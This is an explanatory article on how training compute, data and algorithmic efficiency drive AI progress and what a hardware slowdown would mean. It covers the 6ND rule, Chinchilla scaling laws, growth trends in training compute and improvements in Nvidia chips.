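# Compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as drivers of AI progress, and what a hardware slowdown would do

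## What compute, data and algorithmic efficiency are, and how they combine

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model. The model predicts the next piece of text, a program measures how far off the prediction was, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of such predictions, the model can write, program and answer questions.

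How well an AI model performs depends on the amount of calculation used to train it (compute), the text and other material it learned from (data), and how much the developer's methods achieve with each unit of calculation (algorithmic efficiency). All three have grown as AI systems have improved. It is hard to work out how much each contributed, because researchers need compute to find better methods, and some methods help only in very large training runs.

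### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. (FLOP per second is a speed, and describes a chip. Plain FLOP is an amount, and describes a job.) For training a language model there is a rule of thumb that needs only two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens the model trains on, where a token is a word or part of a word. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Passing one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Running backwards through the network to work out the corrections takes about twice as much compute, another 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

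The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as those that grow with the length of text the model processes at once, but this rarely matters much. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network. For these, N should include only the parameters active on a given token, as it does in the estimates in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

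Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. One chip running nonstop at 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 1,200 years to do this, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

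### What more compute buys

The 6ND rule gives the amount of compute a training run needs, but not how well the resulting model will perform. It also doesn't settle how to divide that compute between model size and training text, since the same amount can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, address both questions. Kaplan and colleagues found that error falls smoothly as compute grows, and they advised using most of any increase in compute to train bigger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text.

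Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and reached a different recommendation, which is to grow model and data in equal proportion. One of their three methods was to fit this formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. E is the lowest loss possible, which is above zero because even a perfect predictor cannot know for certain what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

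Those constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. One sign of the error was that the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that the main cause was a fitting program that had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents added to the error. The new constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, which supports the original paper's practical advice. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla at that ratio, and their other two methods also pointed to about 20, but the old constants implied about 70.

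For each compute budget in the table, N and D are the values that minimize the loss, calculated with the corrected constants, while keeping 6ND equal to the budget.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Best amount of data (tokens) | Size and data penalties together | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10²⁵ | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 |
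| 10²⁶ | 1.02 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 |

Increasing compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ lowers the loss by 0.048. The step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ takes ten times as much compute and lowers it by 0.032. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss remaining above the floor, so the absolute gains keep shrinking. The geometric average probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.1 to 14.8 to 15.3 per cent, with a ceiling of 16.2. These figures also depend on the rounding of the constants. With the original constants, before rounding, the first step would lower the loss by 0.062.

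These figures are somewhat uncertain because the budgets in the table are well beyond those of the runs used to fit the formula. *Skaling* (2026) compared scaling laws and found that the Chinchilla form fitted one large set of training runs almost perfectly, but its prediction error rose from 0.77 within the fitted range to 2.46 far outside it. The formula's constants also come from one collection of text and one way of training. For Llama's budget, the corrected formula gives roughly 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, whereas Meta fitted scaling laws to its own data and judged 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens to be about right.

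### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Chinchilla shows that a better training method can improve a model without more compute. It used about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but divided it differently between model size and training data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

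We can express that improvement in terms of compute. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. A developer who kept training on 300 billion tokens would need a model with 2.2 trillion parameters to reach 1.974. Training it would take about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times what Chinchilla used. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method over the old one.

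The general idea is easiest to see as a graph, with training compute along the bottom on a logarithmic scale and capability up the side. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, describes it this way in its newsletter *Gradient Updates*. More compute moves a developer to the right along the curve. A better method shifts the whole curve to the left, so that the same capability needs less compute. The size of that shift is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, and multiplying it by the training compute gives effective compute:

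effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

If training methods have become three times as efficient since some base year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because training an equally capable model with the base year's methods would have taken that much.

Data affects this product in two ways. The number of tokens, D, is part of training compute, because each extra token adds 6N FLOP. Most estimates count the quality of those tokens as part of efficiency, because a model trained on better text reaches the same capability with less compute. For Llama 3, Meta removed duplicated pages, used smaller models to select high-quality text, and compared mixtures of sources in small trial runs. It credits the gains over earlier versions mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale, and hardly at all to changes in the network's design.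 Epoch AI suspects something similar is true across the field and prefers the term "software progress", since "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer if most of the gain comes from data.

An innovation may not shift the curve to the left by the same amount at every scale. Under the corrected formula, the loss of the 300-billion-token recipe can never fall below 1.949, however large the model. Chinchilla's advantage over it therefore grows with compute, until no amount of compute would let that recipe match Chinchilla's loss. The compute-equivalent gain from a scale-dependent innovation like this one means little unless it is reported with the amount of compute at which it holds.

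### Growth rates and logarithms

All these quantities grow by multiplication, and authors report the growth in different units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has frontier training compute growing fivefold per year, which is the same as doubling every 5.2 months or gaining 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. To convert a yearly factor g:

- doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g
- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

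According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years or gaining 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

Logarithms are also the fair way to compare contributions, because growth factors multiply and so their logarithms add. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold (a round number, for illustration). Effective compute then grows fifteenfold, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Compute supplies 0.70 of that (59 per cent) and efficiency 0.48 (41 per cent). If compute's annual growth factor were halved to 2.5, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year, or 0.88 orders of magnitude, which is about a quarter slower rather than half.

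### Training, experiments and inference

So far, "training compute" has meant the compute used in the run that produces a particular model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The 6ND calculation for Llama covers this stage. In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and solve tasks from examples, human feedback and scored attempts.

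Before such a run, a developer uses experiment compute to try things out. Examples include the roughly 400 models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained and Meta's trial runs with different data mixtures. These experiments also make compute and algorithmic efficiency hard to separate. The Chinchilla recipe counts as an algorithmic gain, but finding it took hundreds of training runs.

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to produce answers. Generating a token requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters, or 8.1 × 10¹¹ for Llama 3.1 405B. Training uses 6N FLOP per token, so a model's total inference compute overtakes its pretraining compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it trained on, which for Llama means 47 trillion. Inference compute can also raise capability directly. The second *International AI Safety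 Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model generates intermediate steps before its final answer, and reports especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

### Measuring capability

Loss is useful to the engineers training a model, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. Two other measures are common.

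METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They took 170 tasks, mostly in software, that range from a second's work to many hours' (fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, for instance, takes about nine minutes). They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, estimated the remaining times, and had AI models attempt them all. For each model they then fitted the curve

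probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The probability is therefore 50 per cent when t equals h, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes 80 per cent. Both are statements about human time. A model with a horizon of one hour may finish an hour-long task in minutes, or fail at it half the time.

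However, multiplying task length by the same factor need not add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

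The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Its purpose is to compare models that never sat the same tests, which happens constantly because benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the underlying model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(slope of the benchmark × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

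A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and a model gets a high value by scoring well on hard tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The claim that ten points mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale is also an assumption, because it depends on the assumed S-shaped curve.

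### Three meanings of a hardware slowdown

A hardware slowdown means that compute grows more slowly, not that it shrinks, because the chips already installed keep working. The term covers three different events. The computing capacity that developers add in a year equals their spending on chips multiplied by price-performance, which is the computing speed a dollar buys.

Chips may improve less from one generation to the next, so that price-performance stalls while spending continues. Or chip makers may produce fewer chips than the trend requires, leaving buyers who have the money with waiting lists or higher prices. A shortage of electricity has a similar effect, because chips can't run without power. Bengio and colleagues name energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. A third possibility is that investors and companies decide to spend less, even though factories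 could deliver more and better chips.

Suppose that spending triples every year and price-performance improves by 50%, so that the computing capacity added each year grows 4.5-fold. That capacity would still grow threefold if chips stopped improving, but only 1.5-fold if spending stopped growing instead. If factories could at most double the number of chips they made each year, and each chip were 50% faster than the previous year's, added capacity would grow only threefold, however much buyers were willing to pay.

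## How fast training compute has grown, and where the growth came from

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B and more than 1,600 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-3, the record-holder in 2020. If the largest runs had grown exactly fourfold a year from GPT-3 onwards, they would have reached 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Fivefold growth would have brought them to 1.1 × 10²⁷, so Grok 4 falls between the two figures, closer to the one for fourfold growth.

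The rate depends on which models one counts and from when. In 2024 Epoch AI reviewed models up to May of that year and got these results:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models of all kinds | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest at any time | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
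| Ten largest language models at any time | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |

("Notable" models are highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best of their time on some recognised test.)

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's 2022 survey found the same rate for notable models, and slower growth before 2010. Compute for the very largest models grew faster than fourfold at first, but its growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. The estimate of 4.2-fold annual growth since 2018 leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which used most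 of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3-fold.

Training compute for notable language models as a group grew much faster, 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, because these models started small and only caught up with the largest models of other kinds around mid-2020. A trend measured from 2017 would mix this catching up with growth at the frontier, so 2020 is the better starting point.

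### Estimating compute from the outside

The 6ND rule needs a parameter count and a token count, and developers of closed models often publish neither. One substitute, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes, starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For example, OpenAI reported that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 30% utilization the run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

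When a developer discloses nothing, analysts have to estimate the number of chips and the running time from other sources. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third-party estimate to arrive at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 30 to 50% utilization, these ranges give a total between about 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the high end nearly eight times the low end.

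When the hardware is also unknown, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It collects models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores on each benchmark. It then uses these curves to estimate the undisclosed model's compute from its scores, and combines the estimates from many benchmarks. This method overestimates the compute of models with unusually good training methods. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models of similar algorithmic efficiency. It also advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

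Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by how uncertain they are. The 90% interval extends a factor of three either way for the best grade, ten for the middle grade and 31 for the worst. GPT-4's estimate has the worst grade. Even with the best grade, the interval for Grok 4 would run from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates, because errors of this size are small next to the total growth. Epoch AI estimates that training compute among the five largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the latest estimates were all too high or too low by a factor of three, the growth rate would be about fourfold or sixfold a year instead of fivefold.

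### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, running them for longer or switching to faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors for models that were among the ten largest since 2018. The shares in the last column are based on logarithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the growth |
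|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | two fifths |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | a third |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | just over a quarter |

The three factors multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because many models lack data on at least one factor. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilization may also have improved, by about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had estimates and Epoch AI left it out. Among the five largest models, the number of chips accounted for a larger share of the growth, nearly half.

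### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth, but run length has an economic limit. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that chips and methods improve during a long run, so a competitor who starts later with better ones can overtake it.

Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can choose only when to start. Starting earlier gives more running time but means using older chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves effective compute proportional to

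T × e^(−gT)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best length of 1/g. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* does the same for a version of this problem.

Epoch AI uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and a 1.35-fold yearly gain in price-performance. Together these give a growth rate of g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, so the best length for a training run is 1/g = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues put this length at 14 to 15 months, and their figures imply much slower algorithmic progress, about 1.7-fold a year.

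This is a soft limit, since by the same formula a run of six or twelve months still achieves about 94% of the effective compute of a run of the best length. A two-year run achieves less than half. The best length also depends on what the developer can change during the run. *The longest training run* included a scenario in which budgets rise as well, which makes waiting to start more attractive and cuts the best length to two and a half months. Epoch AI now gives that scenario less weight, because developers can probably add newly bought chips mid-run.

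Training runs rarely last more than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. But training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold each year since 2020, and at that rate they will reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the number of chips per run would have to grow 1.4 times as fast as it does now. Slower hardware progress would raise the limit only slightly, to 10.9 months if price-performance stopped improving altogether and algorithmic efficiency still tripled every year.

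### What the runs cost

Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. It estimates that the cost of frontier training runs now rises about 3.5-fold a year. Cost grows more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more. Dividing compute's 5-fold yearly growth by 3.5 gives 1.43, close to the yearly gain in price-performance. The cost estimate has risen since September 2025, when Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth at 2.4-fold a year, counting the share of a cluster's cost that falls within the training period. About half of that cost was for chips, and the rest was for other hardware and energy.

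Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, the equivalent run in July 2027 would cost about $6 billion.

### Where the best models left the trend

The largest model is not always the best one. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released months earlier.

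Epoch AI attributes this to advances in post-training. New ways of training models to reason before they answer let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the figure varies with the benchmark. Applying these methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and time, and OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic in programming, so it applied them to a smaller model.

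In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the largest runs but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

Epoch AI expected the departure to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the compute budget. It expected GPT-6 would then probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the old trend has resumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reported limited data on closed models after early 2025. Another year of fivefold growth after Grok 4 would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but Grok 4 remains the largest known run.

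The hardware for a bigger training run exists. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Training one model on all of it for 90 days at 35% utilization would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Final runs and experiments

Even an exact figure for a final training run would leave out most of the compute used to develop the model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that 9.6% of this went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

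Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs from the FLOP, chip utilization and hourly chip prices. By their estimate, final runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo, and drops to about 12% without it. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

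OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

### Training runs and the supply of chips

Training compute has grown much faster than the supply of chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chip supply has lagged training compute for years, with the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips growing about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI.

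Leaving utilization aside, the compute in a training run is a product of four things:

training compute = world computing capacity × the laboratory's share of it × the share of the laboratory's capacity in the final run × running time

World capacity depends on chip sales, and running time is approaching its limit. The two shares can still grow, but neither can exceed 100%.

At the end of 2025, AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide, on Epoch AI's reference assumption that chips take three months to install. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines H100-equivalents by comparing chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's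 laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI. These add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the world total. That share is rough, because the interval for Google DeepMind alone runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and the world total would be only 12 million if chips took six months to install. Much of the remaining capacity probably goes to smaller developers, users of openly released models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that select posts and advertisements.

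The leading laboratories have taken a growing share of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity rose about 17-fold in two years, or fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts more recent growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

A company's share of world computing capacity grows each year by the ratio of its own growth rate to the world's. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world capacity and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. If world capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would need every chip in the world after 3.4 years.

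A laboratory has more room to increase the other share, the part of its compute that goes to the final training run. Final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, and OpenAI had about 11% of world capacity at the end of 2025. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and running time stays fixed, the product of these two shares has to double every year for OpenAI's runs to grow fivefold a year. If OpenAI had all the world's chips and used them only for a single training run, the product would be about 130 times as large as it is now, a limit it would reach after seven years of doubling. A more plausible ceiling would be a third of the world's chips, with a third of those used for the final run, which OpenAI would reach in just under four years.

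From then on, its training runs could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. At 2.5-fold a year, training compute would take two and a half years to grow tenfold, compared with less than a year and a half at fivefold a year.

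## How chips improve, and what follows if they stop

Better chips let compute grow even when developers buy no more of them. Nvidia, which receives most of the money spent on AI chips, had a chip in 2024 that could do about 5,000 times as many operations per second as its chip of 2012. That works out to a doubling every year. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, split the gain into the parts below. (Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist. The shares are based on logarithms.)

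| Source of the gain | Gain, 2012 to 2024 | Share | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 32× | 41% | Two more halvings at most |
| Instructions for matrix multiplication | 12.5× | 30% | Very little |
| Smaller transistors | 3× | 13% | Some, but it comes slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 8% | Some, if models can use it |
| More silicon per chip | 2× | 8% | Only by joining more pieces |

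The split probably understates how much smaller transistors contributed, since matrix multiplication circuits use many transistors. Even so, most of the gain came from changes that designers can make only once or a few times.

### Smaller transistors

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as manufacturers make them smaller.

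For decades, shrinking transistors made them faster without increasing the heat produced per unit area of chip, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. Suppose a manufacturer halves every dimension of a transistor and its voltage. Four times as many transistors then fit in the same area, and each can switch twice as often. But the energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to an eighth, and the total heat from that area stays the same.

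Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, a transistor doesn't shut off properly and leaks current. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that a practical chip needs at least 0.5 volts, and today's chips already run at about 0.7. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current processors.) Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000, but only every 2.7 years after that.

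Transistors are still getting smaller, though more slowly than Moore's law predicts. Tirumala and Wong (2024) give 21 billion transistors for Nvidia's Volta chip, which came out in 2017. Rubin, the newest generation, has 168 billion on roughly the same area of silicon, so the number has doubled every three years. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, the spacing between transistors shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If it shrank equally in both directions, the same area would hold only 1.6 times as many transistors. Ho and colleagues consider this projection pessimistic, because physics seems to allow much smaller transistors.

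The pieces of silicon can't get much bigger, because they already fill the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Nvidia's Blackwell generation got around this by joining two pieces into one chip, and Rubin does the same. Designers could join four, but buyers would then pay for twice the silicon and twice the power, so joining more pieces raises speed per chip much more than speed per dollar.

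### Matrix circuits and shorter numbers

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A general-purpose processor does this inefficiently because it fetches and decodes an instruction for every small step. In Dally's figures, which are for an older manufacturing process, this overhead uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiplication and addition.

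A matrix instruction does a block of multiplications at once, so the chip incurs the overhead only once per block. The overhead then uses 22% as much energy as the useful work, or 16% for 8-bit numbers. Eliminating it would save less than a fifth of the total energy, so designers have little left to gain from reducing it further.

The largest gain came from writing numbers with fewer bits. Multiplying two n-bit numbers takes roughly n² one-bit multiplications, so halving the number of bits cuts the circuit to about a quarter. Ho and colleagues estimate about 300 transistors for a 4-bit multiplier and 4,800 for a 16-bit one. With shorter numbers, the chip also moves less data. In practice, each halving has usually doubled a chip's speed.

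Chips have gone from computing with 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and now 4-bit ones, which leaves only the steps to 2 bits and 1 bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so small groups of numbers share a scaling factor that stretches those values over the range the group needs. A 2-bit number can take only four, which makes it hard to record the small corrections that training depends on.

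Chips can also skip multiplications by zero, which doubles their theoretical speed, but only for models with zeros in the right places. Rubin's headline speed of 50 petaFLOPS (50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) assumes such zeros, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* points out. Its speed for training is 35 petaFLOPS.

### Memory and links between chips

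A fast circuit is useless while it waits for data, and moving numbers takes far more energy than multiplying them. According to Ho and colleagues, reading one 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as a 16-bit operation.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's A100 chip could do 312 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. Its Rubin chip can do about 900, so a program has to reuse each number it fetches about three times as often to keep the chip busy. Nvidia aimed for a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, but SemiAnalysis reported that memory makers were struggling to reach it, and Nvidia now lists 19.2.

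Large models also need fast links, because developers spread them over many chips that constantly exchange results. Rubin's links carry 3 terabytes per second, up from 1.8 for Blackwell. Better memory and links mostly raise utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Large training runs already reach 30 to 50%, so these improvements could at most double or triple the speed of a given chip.

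### From one generation to the next

The table compares four generations of Nvidia chips. Speeds are in petaFLOPS, without skipping zeros.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Blackwell B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| 16-bit speed | 0.31 | 1 | about 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed | 0.62 | 2 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit speed | 1.25 | none | 10 | 35 |
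| Memory (terabytes per second) | 2 | 3 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | about 1,000 | 1,800 to 2,300 |

Rubin is already in use. Nvidia (2026) lists Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle among the companies running it, and Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) puts Rubin's first quarter of sales at nearly $20 billion.

From Blackwell to Rubin, the number of transistors and the 16-bit speed both rose 1.6-fold, while the 8-bit and 4-bit speeds rose 3.5-fold. Nvidia got the larger gain by designing the chip around these shorter number formats. Other uses have gained much less. Nvidia's figures for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, are 34 teraFLOPS for the H100's generation, 40 for Blackwell and 33 for Rubin.

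Power roughly doubled as well. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, concludes that Rubin does not strictly beat Blackwell in operations per joule. The table supports this for 16-bit arithmetic, where Rubin does fewer operations per joule, but in 4-bit arithmetic Rubin does 1.5 to 1.9 times as many. A developer who can't train with low-precision arithmetic therefore gains little from Rubin except a bigger chip.

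### What a dollar buys

Compute growth depends more on speed per dollar than on speed per chip. Epoch AI measures speed per dollar by dividing the combined speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. This price-performance grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%.

That average combines slow growth with a later jump. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew only 6% a year, because buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its close relative, the H200, whose price fell slowly. After they switched to Blackwell chips, price-performance roughly doubled each year. The sample covers so few chip generations that the growth rate depends on the start and end dates. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

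Longer-run estimates are close to Epoch AI's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so it is 37 times as cost-effective, which is also close to 1.5-fold a year. However, for most of those six decades growth relied on shrinking transistors, while recent gains came largely from the one-off changes above. The long record is therefore weaker evidence about future growth than its steadiness suggests.

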